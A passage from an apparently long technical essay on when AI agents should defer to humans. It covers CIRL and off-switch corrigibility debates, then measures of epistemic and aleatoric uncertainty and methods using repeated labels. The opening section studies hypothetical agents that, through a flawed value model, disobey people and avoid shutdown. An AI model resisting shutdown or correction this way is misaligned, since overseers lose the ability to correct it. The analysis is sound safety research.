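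Yudkowsky replied that an AI stops asking when it no longer expects useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. He expects any learning rule people currently know how to write down to settle far from real human values. An AI with a perfect rule wouldn't need an off switch, but it wouldn't accept one either, so a designer who made a small mistake in the rule couldn't fix it.

The blog post concludes that the two men disagree about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct. That seems right, and the off-switch game can't settle the disagreement because it assumes that the AI's starting beliefs are accurate. Even so, both men's arguments imply that deference based on a person's superior knowledge is temporary. The proofs for mentor-based agents present the falling rate of questions as an advantage because it saves people's time, but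 it also reduces oversight, which matters to anyone who wants people to keep control of capable systems.

### When the agent's beliefs are wrong

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a single programming error can remove an AI's reason to obey. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the general framework behind the off-switch game, an AI learns what a person wants by watching and interacting with them. In Carey's example, the AI can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth $2-52\theta$. The person knows whether $\theta$ is 0 or 1, and the AI correctly considers both equally likely. But in 10 percent of cases, a sign error makes the AI calculate the risky action's value as $2+52\theta$.

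The faulty AI calculates that the risky action is worth at least 2 whatever $\theta$ is, so nothing the person says about $\theta$ can change its choice, and a shutdown worth 0 looks worse than carrying on. When $\theta$ is 1, the true result is $-50$. This happens 5 percent of the time, for an average loss of 2.5, which outweighs anything the person can gain in the other cases.

The AI's uncertainty about $\theta$ was accurate throughout. The mistake was in something it was not uncertain about, so no trigger based on its uncertainty would have caught it. The rule of comparing expected gains also fails if the faulty AI makes the comparison.

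Carey found that a hard-wired shutdown command solves this version of the problem. The person orders the safe action and shuts the AI down if it disobeys. This approach is worth 1 in 90 percent of cases and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.9. But a faulty AI will avoid the point where the command works if it can take a route around it. Carey therefore wants a small shutdown module whose code people can verify, in an AI that has no incentive to remove the module even when much of the rest of its program is wrong.

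*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) develops a related idea by giving the agent separate goals for deference, preserving access to the off switch, honesty, low impact and the task itself. It weights them so that no gain on a lower goal can make up for a loss on a higher one. The agent defers because deference ranks above the task, so it doesn't first have to conclude that the person knows better. The paper proves that the chance of violating a safety goal stays bounded even if the agent learns each goal with small errors, but someone still has to define deference correctly.

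*CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, a post by Freedman and Gleave, is less pessimistic about the original approach. They show that deference can fail if the game is repeated, if people make mistakes or if giving feedback is burdensome. In one example, an AI has 100 rounds in which to act and receives an order to shut down after its first proposal. Its best move is to pause and propose something else, because another action might be worth taking. If the person can also reply "wait", the AI obeys the shutdown order. In most of the failures they describe, the AI pauses or acts cautiously instead of carrying out the plan the person rejected, which may be enough to avoid the worst outcomes.

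In a comment on the post, Gleave responds to both Carey and Yudkowsky. Gleave writes that any method can fail if people implement it wrongly, and that an AI that has learned someone's preferences perfectly may not need to defer. The trouble comes when an implementation error makes an AI confident in the wrong preferences, so it doesn't defer when it should. For example, an AI that is wrongly convinced you love vanilla ice cream may treat your request for chocolate as a quirk to overlook. Gleave still prefers an assistant with well-calibrated uncertainty that asks only when it is unsure to one that asks before picking up every mug.

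### Why use epistemic uncertainty at all

If the gain from handing over to a human is what matters, a system should estimate that gain directly. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) recommend this for language model agents in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*. They define an "intervention advantage" as the improvement from stepping in now rather than letting the agent continue. Two runs may be equally likely to fail even though stepping in might rescue only one of them. But the paper reports that researchers have no standard way to estimate or test this quantity.

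The expert's success rate is hardest to estimate in unfamiliar situations, where the estimate would be most useful. Learning to defer requires records of how the expert did on similar cases, and here there aren't any. The network will still produce a number for "defer", but it is extrapolating, just as it is for the other labels. Ebtekar and Cohen distinguish their Golden Handcuffs agent from learning to defer on these grounds. Learning to defer compares the success rates of the system and the expert, whereas their agent responds to novelty, where it has no learned model to compare.

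Epistemic uncertainty can then serve as a proxy for the person's knowledge. The calculation with $+10$ and $-20$ uses only the average probability of 0.7 and the person's error rate $e$, so both values are the same whether 0.7 is the known frequency of a random process or a guess made in ignorance. The kind of uncertainty matters only because it is evidence about $e$. A person probably can't predict the outcome better than the agent if the odds come from a process the agent understands well, but if they come from the agent's lack of experience, there is a fair chance that someone has more.

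Suppose an agent faces 100 such actions. In 50 of them, nobody could know more than the odds. In the other 50, someone could know the outcome but the agent doesn't, and the person it can ask knows the outcome in a fraction $f$ of these. Asking lowers the payoff by 2, as before.

| Policy | Total if $f=1$ | Total if $f=0.5$ | Total if $f=0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Always ask | 200 | 50 | −40 |
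| Ask when uncertainty is epistemic | 300 | 150 | 60 |
| Ask only when the person knows | 300 | 200 | 140 |

In this example, asking only when the uncertainty is epistemic always beats asking every time, and it also beats never asking when $f$ is more than a third. It matches the ideal policy only if the person knows the answer in every epistemic case. These results also depend on the agent being able to tell epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, which is a separate problem.

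Lin and colleagues also keep the distinction because it suggests how to get help, by asking the user when a request is ambiguous and by searching or consulting an expert when a fact is missing.

The stand-in works badly when the person is no better placed than the system, as with the sleep specialists and the cryptographic generator.

Designers don't have to rely on the stand-in forever, because they can record whether the person's decision turned out well each time a system asks. With the values used here, if people know the answer in fewer than a third of the cases the system flags as epistemic, the system would do better not to ask them, and the designers should find other people or a better source.

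## Whether entropy and mutual information measure the two kinds

The entropy decomposition computes three scores from a learner's beliefs, and the scores could mislead because either the beliefs or the formula is flawed. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) argue in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that the formula is flawed, because the scores go wrong even when the beliefs are exactly what Bayes' rule gives for the evidence. They criticize the formula but not the distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, which Hüllermeier, a co-author, defends.

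### Six properties

Wimmer and colleagues list six properties that they think any good set of measures should have. The table gives them for a coin, where the learner has a probability distribution over the coin's chance of heads.

| Property | Does the standard formula have it? |
|---|---|
| No score is ever negative | Yes |
| Epistemic uncertainty is zero if the learner is sure of the chance of heads | Yes |
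| Epistemic and total uncertainty are highest if every chance of heads is equally likely | Total yes, epistemic no |
| Spreading the belief out around the same average raises epistemic and total uncertainty | Epistemic yes, total no |
| Moving the belief towards 50 percent without changing its spread raises aleatoric and total uncertainty | Total yes, aleatoric not always |
| Moving the belief without changing its spread leaves epistemic uncertainty the same | No |

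Total uncertainty depends only on the average prediction, so it doesn't change with the spread of the predictions, as with the four ensembles in the first section. Wimmer and colleagues find that odd, but they grant that the next toss may be equally uncertain in all such cases. If total uncertainty is meant to be uncertainty about the outcome, it doesn't need to change with the spread.

The last property is more interesting. Suppose one learner thinks the chance of heads is anywhere from 30 to 70 percent, and another thinks it is anywhere from 45 to 85 percent. Both ranges are 40 points wide, but the mutual information is 0.039 bits for the first learner and 0.043 for the second. (Wimmer and colleagues give the second figure as 0.08, apparently a slip. The numbers here agree with those of Alamri and colleagues.)

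The effect is much larger near 0 and 100 percent. Two models that put the chance of heads at 50 and 60 percent have a mutual information of 0.007 bits, while two that put it at 0 and 10 percent have 0.052 bits, about seven times as much. It is hard to call this a fault in general, because someone boarding a plane has good reason to care more about the difference between a 0 and a 10 percent chance of a crash than a gambler does about the difference between 50 and 60. Alamri and colleagues prove that anyone who insists on the last property has in effect chosen to judge predictions by squared error instead of log loss. They treat Wimmer and colleagues' list as modelling choices, not rules every measure must obey.

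Wimmer and colleagues also say that spreading a belief out can fail to raise mutual information, and *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) repeats the claim. This appears to be a mistake, because the property only covers spreads that leave the average unchanged, and their example moves the average chance of heads from 70 to 50 percent. When the average is unchanged, total uncertainty stays the same. The average entropy of the individual predictions falls because the entropy curve is an arch, so mutual information, which is the difference between the two, has to rise. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Sale, Hofman and colleagues, 2024), which shares several authors with the paper by Wimmer and colleagues, lists this among the properties that entropy-based measures have.

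### Two coins left, or every coin

The main dispute is about a learner that has narrowed a coin down to two equally likely possibilities, "always heads" and "always tails". Its uncertainty is all epistemic, and its mutual information is 1 bit, the maximum for a coin flip. A learner that considers every bias equally likely, which many people read as complete ignorance, has only the 0.279 bits mentioned earlier.

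Wimmer and colleagues think this is backwards, because the first learner has ruled out everything except "always heads" and "always tails", and a single toss will decide between them. They conclude that mutual information measures conflict between models rather than ignorance. Alamri and colleagues agree that it measures conflict but don't consider this a flaw. For them, what matters is how far the models' predictions are from the average prediction, and that distance is greatest when the models predict "always heads" and "always tails".

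The two sides are measuring different things. This is easier to see if the second learner considers only eleven biases, from 0 to 100 percent heads in steps of 10, all equally likely.

| | Two biases left | Eleven biases left |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about which bias the coin has (bits) | 1 | 3.46 |
| Mutual information with the next toss (bits) | 1 | 0.356 |
| Chance of calling the next toss correctly | 50% | 50% |
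| The same chance after someone reveals the bias | 100% | 77% |

The first row shows how many models are left, and the second shows how much they disagree about the outcome. Disagreement is the better guide for an agent deciding whether to ask about the next toss. Somebody who knows the coin can make the first learner certain of the outcome, but can raise the second learner's chance of guessing correctly only to 77 percent, even though the second learner has far more left to learn.

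A system that decides when to ask for help by counting the models it hasn't ruled out can also ask when it doesn't need to. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2024), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules*, describe a learner that knows only that the chance of a positive result is above 50 percent. It may have infinitely many models left, but if it only has to name the likelier result, the answer is "positive" under all of them.

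The count matters more for planning. It helps an agent that will encounter the same coin a thousand times to know how many questions it takes to determine the bias. The two-coin learner is close to determining it, while the other learner is still far from doing so.

Wimmer and colleagues have a stronger objection, which is to the uniform belief itself. Suppose a learner draws a coin from a drawer that it knows contains coins of every bias in equal numbers. Its average entropy of 0.721 bits describes the drawer. If a stranger hands it a coin instead, and it adopts the same uniform belief because it has no better idea, the average is still 0.721 bits, but no evidence supports it. The stranger's coins might all have two heads, in which case the entropy of each would be zero.

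A safety designer would presumably want the agent to be more careful with the stranger. No formula that takes only the second-order distribution as input can produce this difference, because that distribution is the same in both cases.

### Whether the parts should add up

When there are two possible outcomes, none of the three scores can exceed 1 bit, and neither can the sum of the aleatoric and epistemic scores. If the aleatoric score is 1 bit, the epistemic score must therefore be zero. Yet a learner can know nothing about a coin that happens to be fair. On a natural reading, both scores should then be 1 bit, for a total of 2 bits. Wimmer and colleagues turn this into a short proof that if epistemic and total uncertainty both start at their maximum, on the same scale, the aleatoric part must start at zero, however random the outcome really is.

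The ceiling can prevent a system from deferring even when its models seriously disagree. Suppose half of an ensemble gives a treatment a 20 percent chance of working and the other half gives it 80 percent. Each prediction has an entropy of 0.722 bits, which leaves 0.278 bits for the epistemic part, so a system with the earlier threshold of 0.3 bits would not defer. It could never defer when the average entropy is above 0.7 bits.

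The aleatoric part is also an estimate that the learner makes with limited knowledge. For the earlier coin with two heads, a learner that starts with the uniform belief has an aleatoric score of 0.721 bits before the first toss, 0.363 after ten heads in a row and 0.074 after a hundred. The score is supposed to measure uncertainty that more data can't remove, but here more data removes nearly all of it. Wimmer and colleagues note that such an estimate is not a reliable upper or lower bound on the true aleatoric uncertainty.

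Gruber and colleagues argue that the parts don't simply add even in linear regression, where a statistician fits a straight line to noisy data. The usual range for a new observation at $x_0$ is

$$\hat{y}\;\pm\; t\,\hat{\sigma}\,\sqrt{1+x_0'(X'X)^{-1}x_0}.$$

Here $\hat{\sigma}$ is the estimated standard deviation of the noise, the 1 under the root represents the noise in the new observation, and the other term represents uncertainty about the line's position. If the standard deviations are 4 for the noise and 3 for the line's position, the combined standard deviation is 5, not 7.

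That is less damaging than it sounds, because the variances do add (16 + 9 = 25). Gruber and colleagues themselves show that expected squared error is the sum of noise, estimation variance and squared bias. The multiplier $t$ is a better example of the problem. It accounts for the noise level itself being an estimate. For a 90 percent range, it is 2.35 with three more data points than coefficients, compared with 1.64 when data are plentiful. The extra width comes from ignorance, but the multiplier widens the whole range, including the part due to noise.

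Sale and colleagues offer the best defence of adding aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty to get the total. Like *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, they measure total uncertainty by the lowest expected loss. Aleatoric uncertainty is the expected loss that would remain if the learner were first given the true probabilities. Epistemic uncertainty is the difference, so the two parts add up to the total by definition. This works, but the epistemic score is then the expected reduction in loss from learning the true probabilities. It doesn't measure how ignorant the learner is, and it is only as good as the beliefs used to calculate it.

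### Image classifiers with more data and more noise

Wimmer and colleagues also looked for these effects in trained networks. They used two standard collections of small images with ten classes each, handwritten digits (MNIST) and photographs of animals and vehicles (CIFAR10). For each collection they trained an ensemble of ten networks. They also trained a single network and drew ten variants of it from a Laplace approximation, a bell-shaped approximation to the posterior. They repeated every experiment three times.

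In one experiment they increased the training data from 1 percent to 100 percent of the available images. They expected epistemic uncertainty to fall and the aleatoric estimate to rise towards its true value. Epistemic uncertainty generally fell, but in three of four cases the aleatoric estimate started high and fell too. Epistemic estimates were also mostly low at the start, when the networks had seen little data and made many mistakes.

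In another experiment, they blurred the images to as little as a tenth of the original resolution, or about 3 by 3 pixels. Aleatoric uncertainty rose, as it should. Epistemic uncertainty barely changed and stayed very low even where accuracy fell sharply. The exception was the Laplace approximation on the digits, where epistemic uncertainty rose while the aleatoric score stayed small.

They then trained both methods to tell tall rectangles from wide ones and tested them on irregular polygons. Both became more uncertain. The Laplace approximation assigned almost all of the increase to the epistemic score, while the ensemble split it between the epistemic and aleatoric scores. The Laplace approximation's total was also about five times the ensemble's. When the test shapes were nearly square, so that neither label fitted well, the ensemble behaved roughly as expected, but the Laplace approximation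 again assigned most of the uncertainty to the epistemic score.

These results alone don't show that the formula is at fault. Nobody knew the true amount of either kind of uncertainty, so Wimmer and colleagues could only compare the scores with their own expectations. A poor approximation to the posterior could also explain much of what they saw, and the large differences between the two methods suggest that it explains some of the results. But the aleatoric score can fall without a poor approximation, because it does so in the two-headed coin example, where the posterior is exact.

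### What the alternatives fix

The entropy decomposition remains standard practice for second-order distributions, according to *probly* (2026), which also acknowledges the criticism. Researchers have proposed many replacements.

Sale and colleagues replace entropy with variance, which they split much as Kendall and Gal did for numerical predictions. If $\Theta$ is the unknown chance of heads, the aleatoric part is the average of $\Theta(1-\Theta)$ under the learner's belief, and the epistemic part is the variance of $\Theta$. The epistemic part therefore depends only on the spread of the belief, not its location. When there are more than two classes, they score each label separately and add up the scores. The separate scores can show a doctor which diagnoses are uncertain. For one patient's body scan, both scores were low for melanoma and high for lung cancer and lymphoma, so a hospital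 could ask experts to label more examples of only those two diseases.

Using variance doesn't settle the dispute about the two coins, because the two-coin learner still gets the highest epistemic score, 0.25, while the uniform belief gets 0.083. The choice between variance and mutual information also seems to matter little on the usual tests. Sale and colleagues trained networks on pictures of clothing and checked how well each epistemic score could pick out handwritten digits as unfamiliar, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Mutual information scored 0.895 and variance 0.882. With networks trained on CIFAR10 and tested on house numbers, the scores were 0.760 and 0.761.

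*Not Just How Much, But Where* proposes another score for each class, the variance of its predicted probability divided by twice the average of that probability. Unlike variance alone, this score is extra sensitive to rare outcomes, so it fails the location property again.

Hofman and colleagues let the designer choose any loss under which honest forecasts do best. They also have the learner predict with one of its models, picked at random, rather than with its average belief. Epistemic uncertainty is then the expected extra loss from picking the wrong model. With a loss that counts only wrong answers, this learner has no epistemic uncertainty if it knows the chance is above 50 percent, because all its models give the same answer.

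Under log loss, however, Alamri and colleagues point out that the score is infinite whenever one model rules out an outcome that another allows. This happens with the two-coin learner, and with any ensemble in which one overconfident member assigns such an outcome a probability of exactly zero. If the system asked for help whenever the score passed a threshold, that member alone could trigger the request.

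Other researchers replace the second-order distribution with a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions that the learner considers possible, without any weights on them. A credal set can represent the stranger's coin as every chance of heads from 0 to 100 percent, and a known fair coin as 50 percent alone. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Quantification* (Shaker and Hüllermeier, 2021) traces the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty for such sets to work by Hartley in 1928. The measure generalises the logarithm of the number of options left. For a coin, it equals the gap between the highest and lowest chance of heads in the set, so complete ignorance gets the top score of 1 bit.

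Aleatoric uncertainty is harder to measure with a credal set. Suppose the set contains every chance of heads from 30 to 70 percent. One proposal takes the highest entropy in the set, 1 bit, as the total and the gap of 0.4 as the epistemic part, which leaves 0.6 bits for the aleatoric part. But every chance of heads in that range has an entropy of at least 0.881 bits. Another proposal takes this lowest entropy as the aleatoric part, which leaves only 0.119 bits for the epistemic part. An agent that asks when the epistemic part exceeds 0.3 bits would therefore ask under the first proposal but not the second. Hofman and colleagues say that nobody has yet found a fully satisfactory way to split the total for credal sets. Also, because the set has no weights, one far-fetched model can widen it as much as many plausible ones.

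*On the QUEST for Uncertainty Quantification via Highest Density Regions* (Goring, Paoletti and colleagues, 2026) proposes a volume measure that is the closest thing to a count of remaining models. Its epistemic score is the size of the smallest region of possible models that holds, say, 90 percent of the learner's belief. The paper defines total uncertainty as the aleatoric score multiplied by a penalty for being wrong, rather than as the sum of the aleatoric and epistemic scores. The measure was designed for predicting quantities, but applying it to the two learners is instructive.

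| Measure of epistemic uncertainty | "Always heads" or "always tails" | Every bias possible |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information (bits) | 1 | 0.279 |
| Variance | 0.25 | 0.083 |
| Cost of picking the wrong model, log loss (bits) | Infinite | 0.721 |
| Gap between highest and lowest chance (bits) | 1 | 1 |
| Volume of plausible models | 0 | 1 |

Only the volume measure ranks the learners the way Wimmer and colleagues want, and it does so by assigning the two-coin learner zero epistemic uncertainty, because two points have no volume. An agent that used this measure to decide when to defer would guess heads or tails when it could have learned the answer by asking one question.

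### The same two files under two measures

The choice between measures can change which cases the agent refers to a person. Suppose the earlier agent, which is clearing space on a server, has four models of the chance that somebody needs a file. They give 0.3, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.7 for file A, and 0, 0, 0.3 and 0.3 for file B. The agent can ask someone who knows which pair of models is right.

| | File A | File B |
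|---|---|---|
| Mutual information (bits) | 0.119 | 0.169 |
| Variance | 0.040 | 0.0225 |
| Expected saving from asking, if deleting a needed file costs \$100 and keeping a useless one costs \$1 | \$0 | \$0.50 |
| Expected saving from asking, if either mistake costs \$1 | \$0.20 | \$0 |

A threshold of 0.15 bits on mutual information would send only file B to the person, and a threshold of 0.03 on variance would send only file A. Adjusting the thresholds can't make the measures agree, because they rank the files in opposite order.

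Which file the agent should ask about first depends on what its mistakes cost. If deleting a needed file costs \$100, the agent should keep file A whichever model is right, so an answer about file A wouldn't change its decision, while an answer about file B might let it delete that file safely. If deleting a needed file and keeping an unneeded one each cost \$1, the agent should delete file B whichever model is right, and only an answer about file A could change its decision. Mutual information gives the better order in the first case and variance in the second, but neither formula takes the costs into account.

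## Whether training data can reveal which kind is present

All the measures in the previous section depend on a learner's beliefs about the chances. Those beliefs have to come from training data, and ordinary training data may contain nothing that distinguishes chance from ignorance.

Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, illustrate the problem with a model that predicts from an X-ray whether a bone needs a cast. The model forecasts 50 percent for a large group of scans that it can't tell apart. If every scan is ambiguous, and half of all doctors would recommend a cast for each one, the model's uncertainty is all aleatoric. If doctors can see that half the scans clearly need a cast and the other half clearly don't, but the model hasn't learned to distinguish them, its uncertainty is all epistemic.

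A training set normally has one label per scan, from one doctor. Whether the scans are ambiguous or clear-cut, about half the labels will be "cast", in no pattern that the model can detect, so even a million labelled scans would look the same in both cases.

Checking the model's calibration doesn't reveal which kind of uncertainty is present. The model is calibrated in both cases, since its 50 percent forecasts come true half the time. The learner that draws a new coin from the drawer before every toss has the same problem, because it sees heads half the time whether the drawer holds fair coins or equal numbers of coins with opposite biases.

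Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, cite a 2020 theorem by Barber that makes this a general limit. Suppose each input appears only once in the data, with an outcome of 0 or 1, and someone wants an interval that reliably contains the true chance of a 1 for a new input. Without assumptions about how that chance varies between inputs, the interval must also reliably contain the outcome itself, because the data can't rule out that every outcome was fixed in advance. For something like a fair coin, the interval must then run from 0 to 1 nearly every time.

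### Why no loss rewards honest doubt

Squared error and log loss are strictly proper, meaning that a forecaster minimizes expected loss only by reporting their real belief. Several research groups hoped to extend this idea by training a network to output a second-order distribution, with a loss that would make the distribution accurately reflect the network's epistemic uncertainty.

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) argue that no such loss exists. The core of the argument is short. Let $Q$ be the learner's belief about the chance $p$ of heads, with average $\bar p$, and let $L(R,y)$ be its loss if it reports the second-order distribution $R$ and the outcome is $y$. By its own lights, the learner expects a loss of

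$$\mathbb{E}_{p\sim Q}\big[p\,L(R,1)+(1-p)\,L(R,0)\big]=\bar p\,L(R,1)+(1-\bar p)\,L(R,0).$$

The learner's expected loss depends on its belief only through the average, $\bar p$. Suppose one learner is certain that a coin is fair, and another assigns equal probability to the coin having two heads or two tails. Both have $\bar p=0.5$, so any given report has the same expected loss for both, and the same reports are best for both. Since their honest reports would differ, no loss can make honesty the only best choice for each of them.

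Bengs and colleagues state their theorem more broadly, so that under some conditions it covers losses for which an honest report only ties for best. That version seems too broad. Squared error applied to the average of the report appears to meet one set of these conditions, and an honest report does tie for best under it. But every other report with the same average ties too, so the loss still gives the learner no incentive to report honestly.

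An earlier paper by Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) shows a flaw in the losses that researchers were using. The simplest of these averages the squared error over all the probabilities in the learner's report. Suppose a coin has landed heads 7 times in 10. Reporting "exactly 70 percent" gives an average loss of 0.21 per toss, while a report centred on 70 percent with a standard deviation of 10 points gives 0.22, because any spread adds its variance to the loss. The learner therefore minimizes its loss by reporting complete certainty after ten tosses, and even after one.

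Designers tried to fix this by penalising the learner for moving away from a uniform belief. The weight of the penalty then largely determines how much uncertainty the learner reports. Bengs and colleagues simulated coin tosses and calculated which reported belief minimised the penalised loss. The table gives the spread of that belief in bits, from 0 for a single value to 9.97 for a uniform belief.

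| Penalty weight | Fair coin, 10 tosses | Fair coin, 100,000 tosses | Coin with 5% heads, 100,000 tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 7.38 | 1.58 | 1.55 |
| 0.5 | 9.22 | 2.73 | 2.71 |
| 10 | 9.96 | 4.87 | 4.85 |

After 100,000 tosses, an exact Bayesian learner that started from a uniform belief would have a spread of about 2.7 bits for the fair coin and 1.5 bits for the coin that rarely lands heads. A weight of about 0.5 is right for the fair coin and about 0.1 for the other, so a designer would have to know which coin it was before choosing the weight.

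These results apply to learners that get their second-order distribution by minimising a loss on single outcomes, but not to ensembles or learners that calculate a posterior with Bayes' rule.

Bengs and colleagues trace the problem to the loss, which compares a distribution over probabilities with a single outcome when it would need to compare it with observed probabilities. They add that such observations can't exist even in principle, because each case has one fixed true probability. Ahdritz and colleagues accept the criticism but see a way around it. Although the true probability is fixed for each scan, it can vary among scans that a model treats alike, and several labels for the same scan give a rough estimate of that scan's probability.

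### A second opinion on every scan

Suppose two doctors label each scan independently, writing 1 for a cast and 0 for no cast.

| Pair of labels | If the scans are ambiguous | If the scans are clear-cut |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 25% | 50% |
| 01 | 25% | 0% |
| 10 | 25% | 0% |
| 11 | 25% | 50% |

The two possibilities now look quite different, and a single disagreement is enough to show that the scans aren't all clear-cut.

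The argument about averages no longer applies when each scan has a second label, because the chance that both doctors write 1 is the average of $p^2$, not of $p$. Subtracting $\bar p^2$ gives the variance of the true chances within the group. The variance is $0.25-0.25=0$ for the ambiguous scans and $0.5-0.25=0.25$ for the clear-cut ones. If the learner with the drawer tosses each coin twice before putting it back, it gets two heads 41 percent of the time. The variance is then $0.41-0.25=0.16$, the same figure that Gruber and colleagues' formula gave for uncertainty about the kind of coin.

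Pairs of answers also help with the four models that all give "kichwa" a 50 percent chance of meaning "head". The entropy decomposition classes this uncertainty as entirely aleatoric, but two Swahili speakers would always agree on the translation. If somebody collects pairs of answers for a sample of words with predictions like these, agreement within the pairs will show that the uncertainty is epistemic.

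### Letting the model cheat

Johnson and colleagues turned the second label into a training method. They train a model to predict two people's answers to the same question, giving it the first answer before it predicts the second. They compare this to a student peeking at someone else's answer, which helps only if the student doesn't already know the answer. If the first answer changes the model's prediction of the second, the model hasn't learned the true probability of each answer.

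Let $\hat p(y\mid x)$ be the probability the model gives to answer $y$ at first, and $\hat p(y\mid y,x)$ the probability it gives to $y$ after seeing that the first person answered $y$. The estimated epistemic variance is

$$\hat V(y\mid x)=\hat p(y\mid x)\,\big(\hat p(y\mid y,x)-\hat p(y\mid x)\big).$$

For an ambiguous scan, the first doctor's label doesn't help predict the second doctor's, so the variance is $0.5\,(0.5-0.5)=0$. For a clear-cut scan, the first label determines the second, so the variance is $0.5\,(1-0.5)=0.25$.

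Johnson and colleagues prove that if the model is calibrated at predicting pairs, $\hat V$ equals the average squared gap between its forecasts and the true chances. A small $\hat V$ therefore limits how often the gap can be large. If the model forecasts 50 percent for some coins with $\hat V$ at most 0.0005, at least 95 percent of those coins must have a true chance of heads between 40 and 60 percent.

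For longer answers, such as sentences, they use the ratio

$$C(y\mid x)=\frac{\hat p(y\mid x)}{\hat p(y\mid y,x)}.$$

A calibrated model's ratio for an answer is 1 when the probability it gives that answer is exactly right. If the model gives only answers with a ratio of at least 0.95, at most 5 percent of them will be ones that the people it imitates would never give. Thresholding the probability of a sentence wouldn't achieve this, since a true sentence can be improbable just because there are many other ways to put it.

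For yes-or-no labels, the method doesn't need to assume that the model is calibrated. The designers use a separate set of pairs to measure the error in the model's variance estimates, then widen the intervals to match. The resulting intervals are valid, with high probability, however bad the model is. This doesn't contradict Barber's theorem, because the theorem assumes that each input has only one label.

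### From two labels to many

Ahdritz and colleagues extend the approach to any number of labels. They call a model higher-order calibrated if each mixture of chances it predicts matches the mixture of true chances across the cases that get that prediction. For ambiguous scans, it would predict that every scan has a 50 percent chance. For clear-cut scans, it would predict that half have a 0 percent chance and half have a 100 percent chance. Such a model's aleatoric score equals the true aleatoric uncertainty, averaged over the cases that get the same prediction. This requires no assumption about how the true chances vary.

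Designers can build such a model from an ordinary one trained on single labels. They group cases by the model's forecast, collect $k$ independent labels for a sample of cases in each group, and record the fraction of labels that were "cast" for each case. The collection of fractions becomes the new prediction for the group. Only the sampled cases need repeated labels.

With finitely many labels, the fractions are only rough readings of the true chances. If a model matches the $k$-label data to within $\epsilon$, its distance from the true mixture is at most

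$$\epsilon+\frac{|\mathcal{Y}|}{2\sqrt{k}},$$

where $|\mathcal{Y}|$ is the number of possible labels and the largest possible distance is 2. With two possible labels and $\epsilon=0$, the limit is 0.71 for two labels per case, 0.1 for a hundred and 0.01 for ten thousand. Halving it takes four times as many labels.

Two labels are nevertheless enough if the designers measure uncertainty with the Brier measure, $4p(1-p)$, instead of entropy. Its shape is similar to that of a coin's entropy, and it is 0 for a certain outcome and 1 for a fair coin. Two independent labels disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, so the average Brier uncertainty of a group is twice its rate of disagreement. The general theorem requires more than 70,000 pairs per group to get within 0.1 of the true value with 95 percent confidence, while counting disagreements directly requires only about 740, by a standard bound.

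Estimating entropy takes more labels because groups with the same rate of disagreement can differ in average entropy. Suppose a treatment has a 20 percent chance of working for half the patients in one group and an 80 percent chance for the rest. In a second group, the treatment has a 50 percent chance of working for 64 percent of the patients, is certain to work for 18 percent, and is certain to fail for the other 18 percent. Two independent labels for the same patient would disagree 32 percent of the time in both groups. But the epistemic part of the entropy is 0.278 bits in the first group and 0.36 bits in the second, so a threshold of 0.3 bits would separate them. Ahdritz and colleagues recommend the Brier measure for most practical purposes.

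### What the experiments found

Both teams used CIFAR-10H, in which more than 50 people labelled each of 10,000 small photographs. The share of people who chose each label stands in for that label's true probability, so researchers can compare a model's uncertainty with how much people actually disagreed.

Johnson and colleagues compared each method's predicted epistemic variance with its actual squared error. They also tried a harder version of the task, with extra classes and scrambled pixels in the centre of each image.

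| Method | Predicted | Actual | Predicted, harder task | Actual, harder task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair prediction (better version) | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Evidential deep learning | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.031 | 0.418 |

The ensemble's error almost tripled on the harder task, but its estimate of that error didn't change. Evidential deep learning, one of the methods that Bengs and colleagues criticise, underestimated its error by a factor of eight or more.

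Ahdritz and colleagues tested how closely each method estimated aleatoric uncertainty, measured by entropy. The average error was 0.501 with one label per image, 0.307 with two, 0.088 with ten and 0.026 with fifty. An ensemble of eight networks had an error of 0.308, about the same as training with two labels per image. This is consistent with the results for pair prediction, which concerned variance, because two labels are enough to estimate variance but not entropy.

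The images with the highest share of epistemic uncertainty mostly showed objects from odd angles or very close up, and people identified them easily. Those with the highest share of aleatoric uncertainty were mostly blurred or otherwise unclear. A few, such as one of a cat in someone's arms, looked clear, but labellers had disagreed about them.

Johnson and colleagues also trained a small language model to make true statements about the digits of pi. The model had learned that the 236th digit is 8, and its ratio for "That's eight" was 1.0. For the 2,506th digit, which it hadn't learned, the ratio was 0.094 for a sentence spelling out "seven" and 0.53 for "That's an even number". These are close to the one-in-ten and one-in-two chances of guessing correctly. The ratio sometimes rose above 1, which can't happen in a calibrated model, and it reached the thousands for a few garbled sentences.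 The team therefore suggests rejecting answers whose ratio is far from 1 in either direction.

Their last experiment comes closest to the safety problem. In a simple game, players can take a short cut across a frozen lake, but one patch of ice is unsafe, and its position changes from game to game. The model imitated experts who always knew where the patch was, but it could see the patch only half the time. Plain imitation would teach the model to cross at random whenever the patch was hidden. The team trained the model on pairs of expert routes from games with the same unsafe patch. When the patch was hidden, the ratio was low for routes across the lake, because seeing one expert take such a route would have revealed that the route was safe. After filtering, only routes around the lake remained.

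Uncertainty about a patch that the model can't see is aleatoric under Hüllermeier and Waegeman's definition, because the patch's position isn't among the model's inputs. Under pair prediction, the same uncertainty is epistemic, because both experts know the position. A system deciding whether to ask an expert needs the second classification. Pair prediction also leaves the designer less choice of frame, since anything the labellers know in common counts as knowable.

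### When repeated labels are missing or misleading

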